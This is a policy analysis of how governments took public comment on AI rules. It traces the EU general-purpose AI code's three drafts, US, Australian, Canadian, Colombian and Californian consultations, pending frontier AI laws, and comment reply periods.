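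The second draft drew 336 submissions. In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission had promised a third draft in the week of 17 February, but the chairs took about three weeks longer. The delay reduced the number of submissions they had to read each working day from 25 to about nine. The final code came out ten weeks after the Act's May deadline, but the Commission kept the August date for the duties to take effect, 23 days later.

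### The list of systemic risks

In Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs listed six risks that companies would have to treat as systemic:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over autonomous models;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
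- large-scale discrimination.

They asked which other risks belonged there, and how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

The digital rights group CDT (2024) complained in its submission that the chairs had put discrimination last, defined it narrowly, and left out invasions of privacy and sexually abusive content. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, asked the chairs in its *EU AI Act* comments to reconsider the whole approach and focus on risks with stronger recent evidence.

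In the second draft, the chairs cut the list to five by merging automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". CDT had got privacy and abusive images into the text, but the chairs put them on a separate list of risks that companies only had to consider. They said they wanted to make clear which risks came first while leaving companies flexibility to identify others.

The chairs then moved discrimination to the weaker list as well. In the third draft, companies had to set risk tiers, the levels of danger used to decide on safeguards, only for the selected risks. The chairs described this step as "optional for other systemic risks" in their summary, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), they argued that other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as data protection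 law, dealt better with the remaining risks.

The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) answered two further reasons given for the new list. The first was that the list matched safety frameworks many companies already used. The participants replied that all but one of those frameworks made no serious attempt to cover human rights and child abuse. The second was that harm to people's rights arises more clearly in finished products than in the underlying models. The participants replied that the Act requires providers to assess every systemic risk, whichever level it arises at.

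The final code still names four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. But signatories must also analyse whether other risks, such as major accidents or child sexual abuse material, are systemic. Torchio and Goodger (2025) compared all four versions in a policy brief, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*. They welcomed this approach as an end to the two-tier list, but still wanted the AI Office to add discrimination explicitly.

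Rights groups gained ground on abusive images, which the chairs had at first mentioned only in a question, but lost ground on discrimination. They would have done better there if the chairs had kept the first draft's list unchanged. Hugging Face made the same objection to the third draft's list as to the first, so two more rounds had not led to the rethink it wanted.

### Independent evaluation

The first draft would have committed companies to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing any model with systemic risk. The chairs asked when such testing was appropriate and who was qualified to do it. The Disruptive Competition Project objected that legislators had rejected mandatory outside assessment when negotiating the Act. It added that very few outside organisations could do the work in time.

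The chairs described the disagreement over outside assessment in a box in the second draft. Providers feared that mandatory assessment would amount to needing official approval before release, and some respondents wanted it to be voluntary. Others wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft. As a compromise, the chairs proposed that a company would not need an outside assessor for a particular risk if it could show that its model added no risk beyond those already on the market and it had the expertise to assess the risk itself. A company that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could also rely on its own staff. It could reject an assessor's advice if it recorded the disagreement.

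Few people had objected to outside testing after release, so the chairs mainly added detail to that provision, promising researchers legal protection and "non-restrictive" access to models. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry-side submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that such access went far beyond current practice. This objection would have been hard to make to the first draft, which promised only "sufficient access".

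The third draft narrowed outside evaluation further, according to a legal news summary in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). A civil society letter published by CDT (2025) pointed out that outside assessment applied only to risks the companies had identified. Under the new risk list, a company that decided discrimination was not a systemic risk of its model would not need anyone else to check for it.

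The final code makes outside assessment the default for new models with systemic risk, but exempts those that are about as safe as models already in compliance. Torchio and Goodger approved, and thought the exemption might matter little because companies want each new model to differ from the last. Safety groups had wanted a firm requirement, as had Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, according to CSIS, and they got most of what they wanted. Companies that had wanted assessment to be voluntary won only exceptions.

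### Performance indicators

The chairs planned to attach key performance indicators, or specific tests of compliance, to the code's measures. The first draft contained almost none, which the chairs attributed to lack of time. The feedback form included repeated questions about which indicators participants would add.

The second draft had dozens of indicators. For example, a company would define an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks it had identified, and would give outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. The chairs called the indicators preliminary and strongly encouraged comments on them.

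The industry-side submission asked the drafters to simplify the measures and indicators and to focus on outcomes. CSIS, which was broadly sympathetic to the code, also wanted them to streamline the code's internal deadlines and make clear that missing one would not lead to a fine.

In March, the chairs dropped the indicators. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) told participants in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* not to expect any in the final version, and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. In the copyright section, though, the chairs kept some indicators as part of the measures and removed others, according to *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May.

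Removing the indicators was probably a success for industry. But the chairs gave simplification as their general aim for the third draft, and did not say in its opening statement who had asked for the removal. They may also have been unable to write good indicators in time, since they had warned in December that many were unfinished.

In the first draft, the chairs proposed that companies review their own safety frameworks every year. In the second, they proposed a review every six months. The industry-side submission described the six-monthly reviews as redundant and requested their removal. The final code requires a review at least every 12 months. A researcher who compared it only with the second draft would record a concession to industry, even though the requirement had not changed from the first draft.

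### Copyright

Copyright owners and AI companies disagreed about which websites a company may copy for training. In the first draft, companies would take reasonable measures to avoid pirated sources, such as those on a Commission watch list. The second draft covered "widely known" sites that infringe copyright on a commercial scale. The third covered only sites that courts or public authorities had recognised as pirate services.

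Rättighetsalliansen's *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, from a Swedish group that represents copyright owners, warned that companies could copy from any pirate site not on an official list while slow court cases continued. Bruegel (2025), an economic think tank, complained instead that the third draft still restricted training too much. In their note to the draft's copyright section, the chairs said that they had kept the core of the earlier drafts "in a simplified and clearer form". Companies can follow an official list more easily than a vague description, but replacing the description with a list leaves copyright owners to get each site added.

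The industry-side submission had also asked the chairs to delete two copyright measures from the second draft, arguing that both forced companies to prove their innocence. The first required companies to check datasets they obtained from others, partly by examining random samples. The second required them to make reasonable efforts to ensure that they had lawful access to the works they used. The chairs kept a version of the lawful access measure. The dataset check is gone, because the final measures apply only to material that companies collect by crawling the web, as Torchio and Goodger complain. Other companies may well have asked for that deletion too.

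A third dispute concerned models that reproduce works from their training data. In the first draft, the chairs encouraged companies to avoid overfitting, which happens when a model learns its examples so closely that it can repeat them. In the second draft, they asked companies to make their best efforts to prevent it. COMMUNIA (2025), a group that campaigns for wider access to culture and knowledge, reported that the final code has no measure aimed at what a model memorises. Companies must instead use technical safeguards to stop their models from producing infringing copies.

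Participants could not comment on that final wording because the third draft was the last one open for consultation (COMMUNIA, *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). The AI Office was not bound by any equivalent of the American logical outgrowth test.

### Who got to meet the drafters

Because model providers were the "main addressees" of the code, the Commission invited them to separate workshops with the chairs in each round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. Providers could therefore speak to the drafters in a small group before the text was written, which is when American officials are thought to be easiest to persuade. Other participants could give their views through the summer consultation and the large working groups.

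Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in April 2025 that industry had privileged access through these workshops and through meetings with the Commission. Industry representatives thought they had too little influence. Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, two lawyers writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, pointed out that providers made up only about 4% of participants, and that the Act lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up a code but describes other groups as supporting the process. They argued that providers deserved a more prominent role because they understood the technology and would have to apply the rules.

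Both complaints can be true. Hundreds of other participants outnumbered the companies in the working groups, but the companies also had meetings the others could not attend. Headcounts are a poor guide to influence here because the chairs decided what to write without a vote.

The Commission responded mainly by being more open, and promised to send minutes of the provider workshops to all participants. In March 2025, it announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) that the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build products on others' models. In its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC thanked the chairs for a civil society workshop. This was a real improvement, but the extra workshops came after two drafts had already settled much of the code's structure.

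Torchio and Goodger report that experts from the working groups described a distinct lack of transparency from the Commission in the final months, beginning around the third draft. During this period, major companies were threatening not to sign and the US administration was trying to influence the text. Torchio and Goodger believe that companies won significant concessions in these months, but that the Commission managed most of the process skilfully.

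### What three rounds achieved

The three comment periods add up to 60 days, the usual length of a single comment period in the United States. If the AI Office had instead given participants 60 days on the first draft and then published a final code, they would have had time to consult their members and commission research. But they could not have commented on the performance indicators, the six-monthly reviews, the exceptions to outside assessment or the two-tier risk list, because the chairs had not yet written them.

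Successive drafts let people respond to the chairs' answers to earlier comments as well as to their proposals. Rights groups could see by December that the chairs had put their concerns on a weaker list, and by March they could dispute the reasons. Companies could object to a 30-day deadline instead of guessing what the chairs meant by "sufficient access". A single 60-day comment period on something like the third draft would also have given people this much detail, but the chairs would already have had months of work to defend.

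Nobody had long to respond to any one draft. An organisation that answered everything had to write four submissions, including one for the summer consultation, in about eight months. A group with one policy officer would have struggled more than a company with a legal department. The number of responses fell only from 354 to 336 between the first two drafts, so the Christmas deadline did not drive many participants away. It could still have changed who responded, or how carefully.

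It is unclear how much written comments contributed to the changes between drafts. The code was voluntary, so companies could refuse to sign it, which gave them bargaining power regardless of the comment period. It would have seriously embarrassed the Commission if no major developer had signed. Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 gave American companies a powerful ally. The chairs might have made many of the same concessions even with one round of comments or none.

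The AI Office could help settle this because it collected unusually good data. The form asked respondents what kind of organisation they represented and had them rate each provision on a four-point scale, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". With those ratings, researchers could check whether the chairs moved towards the average participant or towards the providers. But the Office promised to keep the responses confidential. Some groups published their own submissions, but these probably over-represent organisations that campaign in public. The Office could still publish totals for each type of organisation without naming anyone.

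### The code in late 2026, and a second code

As of December 2026, signing the code is still voluntary, but the legal duties behind it have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, on the timetable set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Most large Western developers signed, with Meta the main exception. The AI Office is due to review the code by 2027.

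EU law doesn't prescribe how officials must draft a code of practice, so the Commission can choose a different procedure each time. Torchio and Goodger wanted the Commission to adopt fixed guidelines, and saw the next code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content, as a chance to improve the process.

The Commission changed the timetable for that code. It published the first draft on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 23 January 2026. This gave participants 37 days, compared with 14 for the first draft of the general-purpose code, although the period again included Christmas. The Commission planned only one more draft, for around March, before a final text in about June, so participants had one fewer chance to respond to the drafters' changes.

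## Other consultations on AI rules: open questions and drafted texts

Participants saw three drafts of the EU code before it was finished. Most governments that have consulted on AI have asked the public only once or twice, and some asked before they had written anything. The first four consultations in this table began with open questions, and the other four with a draft.

| Consultation | Days open | Draft? | Responses | Published reply? | What changed |
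|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, open model weights, 2024 | 30 | No | About 330, three-quarters from individuals | No, but the final report quotes some comments | No earlier text to compare; the agency advised monitoring, not restrictions |
| US, AI Action Plan, 2025 | 37 | No | 10,068, of which 93% from individuals | No | No earlier text to compare; the plan met some common requests and left out others |
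| Australia, responsible AI, 2023 | 64 | No, a discussion paper | 510, including many from firms and research bodies | Yes, after 166 days | The government set up a temporary expert group |
| Canada, AI strategy, 2025 | 30 | No | More than 11,000 | A summary, after 94 days | No earlier text to compare |
| Colombia, AI roadmap, 2024 | 8 | Yes | 73, more than half from academics | No | Little that outsiders could see |
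| California, frontier AI report, 2025 | About 21 | Yes | More than 60, mostly from academia, industry and civil society | Yes, in the final report | Additions and clarifications, but the same approach |
| California, automated decisions, 2024–25 | 89, then 24 | Yes | More than 600 in the first round, from businesses, unions, privacy groups and others | Yes, as state law requires | A much narrower scope |
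| US, reports from frontier developers, 2024 | 30 | Yes | Trade groups and research organisations, among others | No | The rule never became final |

Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of publishing a draft from the other differences between these governments. But the last column shows that a draft has the practical advantage of letting outsiders see whether officials changed course. Neither of the two largest consultations, with more than 10,000 responses each, led to a change that anyone can confidently trace to the comments.

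### Open model weights

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, gave the public 30 days to comment on AI models whose weights anyone can download (NTIA, 2024). Developers cannot take these weights back after release, and users can remove a model's safeguards. But open weights let researchers and small companies use powerful models without depending on a few large developers.

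The agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, a study of this one consultation, Aaronson (2025) found that most respondents concentrated on one or two questions, and that most seemed to support openness while worrying about its risks.

Four months after the deadline, the agency published its advice to the president. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions at that point or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for growing risks and prepare to act.

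Most commenters wanted roughly this advice, but the wider public may not have. Aaronson cites a 2023 online poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported making powerful AI models open source and 47% opposed it. Officials might also have given the same advice without the comments, since they described it as following long-standing government support for wide access to digital technology.

Aaronson's main complaint is that the agency did not respond to the comments or include any details about them in its report. The second part is overstated. NTIA said it had based its findings in large part on the comments and other outreach, including two public events. It also quoted individual commenters in its endnotes, including OpenAI on how it had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, and Thorn, a child protection group, on AI-generated abuse images. But commenters who had argued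 for restrictions could not learn from these quotations why the agency had rejected their arguments.

### Did three governments listen?

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared the American consultation with Australia's and Colombia's. They listed the respondents by type and examined how each government publicised its consultation and what background material it provided. They also looked for evidence that officials used the answers, and placed each country on a standard scale that runs from informing the public to letting it decide.

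The researchers found that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public. They rated none as responsive, because none "really took the comments they received and changed policies".

Australia looks somewhat better than that on their own evidence. Its government published a discussion paper and took written submissions for about nine weeks. It also held a virtual town hall and 11 round tables, which drew 549 participants in total. In January 2024, it published an interim response that linked people's concerns to planned measures and replied to points from particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. Many respondents had asked for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards and promised to consider a permanent one.

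That is a modest concession, and the group's work ended in September 2024. The same month, the government proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI and consulted again. In December 2025 it published a national AI plan that relied mainly on existing laws instead. A researcher who judged Australia's responsiveness in September 2024 would therefore have rated it more favourably than one who judged it 15 months later.

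Aaronson and Moreno's method also limits what they can show about influence. They searched official documents and speeches for signs that governments had used the comments, rather than checking requests one by one, as Shapiro did for US rules. They chose countries that had published the comments they received, so they probably left out some less open governments. Their finding could therefore overstate how much governments in general use comments, even if it understates how much Australia did.

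They also criticise all three governments because less than 1% of the population responded. This is a demanding standard, since 1% of Australians would be more than 250,000 people. Low turnout matters if a government treats comments as a measure of public opinion, but a few dozen well-informed responses may be enough if it wants technical information.

### Ten thousand answers to a question with a fixed goal

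On 23 January 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House science office then asked the public what should be in it. According to NITRD's official page of submissions, *Comments Received in Response to*, the plan was meant to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI and to keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering companies.

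The White House asked for comments before it had a draft, when officials should be easiest to persuade, but it had already chosen the goal of making American AI companies more dominant. People could suggest ways to reach that goal, but those who wanted stricter regulation were arguing against it. So even an early consultation can come after the decision that some commenters care about most.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to analyse the responses. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that about 95% of the individual submissions concerned AI and copyright, and that more than 90% were very short and negative and made no substantive proposals. IFP identified 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them, including 1,129 about infrastructure and 605 about gathering evidence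 of AI's risks.

The White House published the 28-page plan in July. IAPP's *AI in every home* compared it with comments from 755 organisations and academics. The plan met common requests for AI education, more electricity and data centres, and cooperation between government and companies. But it did not mention copyright, propose a general privacy law or set safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, although commenters had often asked for these.

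The comments probably had little to do with some of the matches. Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day in office and announced a huge private data centre project on his second, before the White House had asked for comments. The comments are more likely to have influenced the plan's heavy reliance on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, despite cuts to the agency's staff and budget. Many commenters had supported NIST's work on AI risks. But officials may have chosen NIST only because no other agency could do the work.

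The number of comments mattered little. More than 9,000 individuals had written, nearly all of them worried about copyright, but the plan did not address it. In his speech launching the plan, Trump said copyright enforcement should not go so far that it inhibited innovation. British ministers dropped their preferred option on copyright after a similar outcry, but they were also losing votes in Parliament. The American commenters had no comparable pressure behind them and no legal right to a reply.

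### Summarising Canada's consultation

Canada's government used the same approach for its AI strategy, asking open questions for 30 days in October 2025. According to *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, a summary page from the innovation ministry (ISED), 35% of respondents came from technology and cybersecurity and 15% from arts, entertainment and recreation. Ministers also appointed a task force of 28 people, who contributed their own reports.

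In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, criticises the 30-day limit, which the government did not extend. She argues that short deadlines favour people with time and resources over small businesses, civil society groups and busy individuals. The high turnout does not refute this, because a consultation can attract thousands of people and still miss those who needed longer.

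Geist's *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026) describes how the Canadian government used four AI models to find common themes in 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The themes were broad. Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) lists safety-focused research, transparent governance with risk-based regulation, and Canadian-controlled computing infrastructure among them.

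Few people would object to most of these aims, so the summary did little to help decide between competing proposals. The Canadian news site BetaKit noted in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that readers could not tell who held a particular view or how many people did. BetaKit's own keyword count of the responses found a divided public. According to its article *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the minister's office did not explain how it had weighted the answers but pointed to the full data file it had published.

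That file at least lets outsiders test the Canadian government's summary. The EU's AI Office kept the responses to its code confidential, so outsiders cannot check its account of what people wanted. But a keyword count shows only which subjects people mentioned, and even a better summary would not show whether their answers changed the strategy.

### Two drafts with very different timetables

Colombia's science ministry released a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI on 27 January 2024, opened it for comment two days later and closed comments on 6 February. It published the final version on 12 February, which left officials three full working days between the deadline and publication.

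Even that short comment period was hard to use. Aaronson and Moreno found that the ministry had not included the draft in its announcements on its website and social media, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry told them by email that its staff had analysed the comments and added the relevant ones to the final document. But the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, and did not identify any changes that came from the public.

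Three working days might be enough to read 73 forms and correct mistakes, but not to study a different approach. The ministry had also consulted academics and industry before publishing the draft. Under its timetable, the public could influence little more than the wording.

California took longer over a similar policy report. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked three experts to recommend a better approach. Their working group showed a draft to specialist reviewers, published it on 18 March 2025 and invited public feedback for about three weeks. It released the final version on 17 June, about ten weeks after the feedback deadline.

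*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter that summarises criticism of the draft and lists the revisions to each section. For example, commenters agreed that the amount of computing power used to train a model is a flawed way to decide which developers to regulate, but some still thought it was necessary, while others wanted the report to reject it more firmly. The final version strengthened the case against relying on computing power alone.

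The group also added a reference to protecting whistleblowers who are not employees, and put more emphasis on defining reportable incidents narrowly at first, so that agencies would not receive more reports than they could handle. It left the scope largely unchanged, despite requests to cover more about jobs, education and particular uses of AI.

The revised text matches some of what commenters asked for, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the comments. Bommasani and colleagues attributed the revisions to feedback, further review and rapid change in the field, but didn't say which of these led to each revision. They also kept individual responses anonymous. The group did show readers what it had changed and which criticisms it had not accepted, which is more than the American or Colombian governments had offered.

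The report was also easier to change than a regulation. Its writers were academics and policy experts who did not have to defend a government's position, and no company had to obey the text. Their willingness to revise it does not show that an agency would have been as willing to revise a rule.

### From the California report to SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in September 2025 and presented it as building on the report's recommendations. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect certain whistleblowers. All three resemble ideas in the report, although the working group had not endorsed any particular bill.

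A comment on the draft report could therefore influence the statute only if the working group accepted it and legislators then acted on it. The final report included the reference to whistleblowers outside a company's workforce, but SB 53's specific protections cover only employees who work on serious safety risks. Legislators also dropped a requirement for outside audits from an earlier version of the bill, even though the working group had recommended more independent assessment.

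The law's thresholds also follow the working group's advice only in part. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts heavier duties on their developers if annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Legislators followed the advice not to use computing power alone, at least for the heavier duties. But they added company size, which the working group had also warned against using because small developers can build risky models.

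Companies, safety groups and others lobbied legislators directly throughout this period, so similarities between the report and the statute do not prove that feedback on the report influenced the law. The draft may have been valuable to commenters mainly because it appeared before Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added the main safety requirements to SB 53 in July 2025. People who commented in the spring contributed to a report that legislators would use as a starting point, while those who waited for the bill had to ask for amendments.

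### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes regulations under the state's privacy law, had to answer comments on its rules for automated decisions. These rules apply to businesses that use software to make important choices about people, such as whom to hire. They show what can happen to a detailed AI regulation under a state version of notice and comment, though they are not frontier AI rules.

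The agency asked open questions in early 2023 and discussed drafts at public board meetings from late that year. It formally proposed the rules in November 2024 and set a comment deadline of 14 January 2025, which it later extended to 19 February because of the Los Angeles wildfires.

| | Proposal, November 2024 | Revised text, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Software that makes a decision, replaces human judgement or substantially helps a person decide | Software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement |
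| Advertising based on people's behaviour | Covered | Removed |
| Using personal data to train certain systems | Covered by the automated decision rules | Removed from those rules |
| Types of important decision | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods, as well as jobs, housing, lending, education and healthcare | Kept jobs, housing, lending, education and healthcare |

Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants and a manager then chooses among them. The proposal could have covered the software because it substantially helped the manager choose. Under the revised text, the employer can avoid the rules if the manager understands the ranking, has authority to reject it and considers other relevant information.

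Businesses had asked for a narrower scope, while unions and privacy groups wanted broad protection. The board moved towards the businesses' position, but others had also asked it to pull back. A group of state legislators argued that the agency was exceeding its authority, and Newsom urged it in April 2025 to avoid overreaching. One board member, Alastair Mactaggart, had opposed the proposal as too broad before the formal comment period began.

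The board also had agency staff estimates that the revisions would cut businesses' first-year compliance costs by well over half. The comments may have supplied useful arguments about cost and legal authority, but the governor's intervention gave the board a strong political reason to accept them.

The agency took comments on the revised text for 24 days. California law requires at least 15 days for changes that are substantial but still related to the original proposal. That minimum is shorter than the second round the federal government normally holds. The agency made few important changes after that round and adopted the rules in July. Privacy groups could object to the narrower scope, but by then the board had settled on a compromise with its critics.

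State law also required the agency to summarise objections and recommendations and explain its response to each, so its reasoning is much easier to check than that of the White House or Canada's innovation ministry. But readers cannot tell from a written reply to a business's argument how much the governor's letter influenced the board.

### A proposal that lost its legal basis

In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that later issued the AI diffusion rule, proposed that developers of the most powerful AI models report to it quarterly. The rule would have applied to companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planning to within six months, and to owners of very large computing clusters. They would have had to describe their safety tests and how they protected their models' weights.

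BIS gave the public 30 days to comment, until 11 October. It asked about the reporting schedule, the security of the information and the technical thresholds. These were useful questions for companies that would have to comply, but the department had already decided that it wanted mandatory reports. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered it to collect them under the Defense Production Act.

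Some commenters doubted that this law gave the department enough authority. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 101 days after the comment period closed, and BIS never finished the rule, so nobody can tell whether the commenters' argument would have succeeded.

The new administration had to act to get rid of the diffusion rule, because BIS had already adopted it, but it could end the reporting rule by doing nothing. Taking comments before adopting a rule therefore protects companies from a rule whose government supporters have left office, but those who support the policy can lose it entirely if the comment process is slow.

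### Who supplies the evidence

In *Honest Brokers*, Tran and colleagues examined who cites evidence in US consultations on AI. They searched the Federal Register and chose 40 consultations, run by 10 agencies, that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

These consultations drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical letters and unusable files, leaving 2,664 comments. They then used language models to find the sources each comment cited and checked the results against comments they had annotated by hand.

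Businesses were the largest group but cited relatively few sources, about four in a comment of typical length. Comments of the same length from trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many, and those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more than twice as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did. This suggests that companies may leave much of the legal argument to their trade associations, so comparing individual companies with charities could understate how well industry as a whole documents its case.

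Looking only at public comments, Tran and colleagues found little support for some researchers' fear that AI companies will overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. They also found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so more than others. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 made about 55% of these self-citations, and those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

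Citations are only one form of evidence, however. A developer that describes the results of an unpublished safety test or the cost of complying with a rule gives officials new information without citing anything. A civil society group that cites 20 published articles may give them less new information, because officials could have found those articles themselves. The study therefore shows that businesses document their claims less thoroughly, but it doesn't show that they tell officials less.

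Tran and colleagues describe businesses as advocates for particular policies and civil society groups as "honest brokers" who broaden the available options. This interpretation is less well supported than their counts, because they did not examine which policies the comments supported or how commenters used each source, and a commenter can cite many different sources to support a single demand.

The study also measures the evidence people supplied but not its influence. Many of the consultations have not led to any regulation, so there was no outcome to compare with the comments. Businesses might do well despite citing less, as listed companies did in the study of SEC rules, or they might persuade officials in meetings. The sample includes only consultations that produced a government response, so it cannot show how often an agency collected evidence and did nothing with it.

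### Which frontier AI rules are open to comment

This table shows how the public could comment on pending frontier AI rules in the United States in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Opportunity to comment |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | None on the finished statute; normally at least 60 days on any proposed state regulations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | None on the finished statute; normally at least 45 days on any proposed state regulations |
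| Minimum standards under the White House accord | Due by 31 January 2027 | No public procedure announced |
| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Before Congress | Letters to members and testimony at any hearings; federal notice and comment would normally apply to later regulations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Informal feedback to its sponsors; federal notice and comment would normally apply to later regulations |

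The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large AI developers. These companies will soon have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Legislators have settled those duties, but state officials may still have to decide details such as what a report should contain.

If New York officials set AI rules through regulations, state law normally requires them to publish a proposal, take comments and publish an assessment of those comments. They can act faster in an emergency, or issue guidance without going through the full procedure. Technical advice is probably most useful now, before the state's new AI office has drafted anything.

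Illinois has more left to settle because its law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state. Someone will have to decide what auditors check and how independent they must be. If a state agency sets these details through regulations, it must take public comments and then submit the rules to a committee of legislators. If the agency leaves them to companies and auditors, the public may have no formal chance to comment.

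From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise legislators each year on whether to update the definitions in SB 53, including which models and developers the law covers. The department must consider input from academics, industry and others, but the law does not set a fixed comment period or require the department to answer each response.

The White House's timetable is much tighter. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January. A 60-day comment period that opened on 5 December would end on 3 February, after the standards were due, though voluntary commitments probably don't require a comment period. Companies that signed the accord have an obvious way to discuss the standards with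 officials, while outsiders would have to ask for one.

All three proposals in Congress would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, as Transformer explained in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Notice and comment would normally cover the regulator's general rules but not its decisions about individual companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The public could probably comment on the rules for granting approval but might have no say in whether a particular model is approved.

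The SAFE AI Act is the least settled of the three, because its sponsors have published it only as a discussion draft and can still change any part of it. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. White House review and public comment could take about eight of those months, leaving the regulator about ten to write the rules and deal with the comments.

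## Procedures that raise the influence of comments

Besides changing the length of the comment period, a regulator planning a new AI rule can let commenters respond to one another, publish several options before releasing a draft, approach people who never comment, or ask the affected parties to write the draft themselves.

Advocates often say these procedures make public input count for more. They could mean that a procedure attracts more comments or a wider range of commenters, or that it makes decision-makers more likely to act on the comments. Commenters are easy to count, so researchers know much more about who takes part than about how participation affects decisions.

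### Letting commenters answer one another

In a reply period, people can respond to comments that others have already filed. A few US statutes, including the Clean Air Act, require one, but agencies usually decide for themselves whether to offer it. Balla searched the Federal Register from January 2008 to January 2011 and found only 70 documents that mentioned a reply period, including a few duplicates. More than half came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and only ten agencies used reply periods.

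Most of these periods added one or two weeks. The FCC allowed 14 days for replies in *Deadlines Established for Filing Comments and Reply Comments* (2011) and 30 days in *Amendment of the Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011).

FCC officials told Balla that reply periods improve the first round of comments. They said a company that expects a rival to check its figures has less reason to exaggerate or ask for everything it could want, so officials learn which points really matter to it. They also found the replies more immediately useful than the first comments, because the argument had narrowed by then. This is a plausible account of how reply periods could make comments more influential, but it comes from the people who run reply periods, and Balla did not compare rules with and without them.

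In Balla's only case study, an agency refused a request after receiving replies. On 26 April 2010 the FCC proposed new fees for the companies it regulates, with comments due on 4 May and replies on 11 May. It received nine comments and five replies. Global Crossing, a telecoms company, asked the FCC to limit the total fees charged to operators of undersea cables. Verizon and Qwest opposed this in their replies, and the FCC sided with them. If their objections persuaded the FCC, the reply period made Global Crossing's comment less successful and those from Verizon and Qwest more successful. The share of requests an agency grants could therefore fall even as comments gain influence.

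Reply periods are easy to run badly. In 2009 the US Copyright Office set the same deadline for comments and replies, so nobody could answer a comment filed on the last day. A company can also save its best evidence for its reply, when its opponents can no longer respond. At an ACUS committee meeting in 2011, the administrative law scholar Jeffrey Lubbers asked whether replies should address other people's comments or a list of questions from the agency.

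Balla recommended that agencies promise to post comments online within a stated time, which would help people who want to reply to them. He wanted to encourage reply periods but not require them, partly because they take staff time. The Department of Transportation had already urged its agencies to use reply periods more, with little effect. One of its officials said that agencies under pressure to finish quickly thought replies caused delay.

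### Publishing options and successive drafts

An agency that has not settled on a design can publish several and ask people to compare them. In the United States, this also makes it easier to pass the logical outgrowth test, because the agency has given the public notice of every option.

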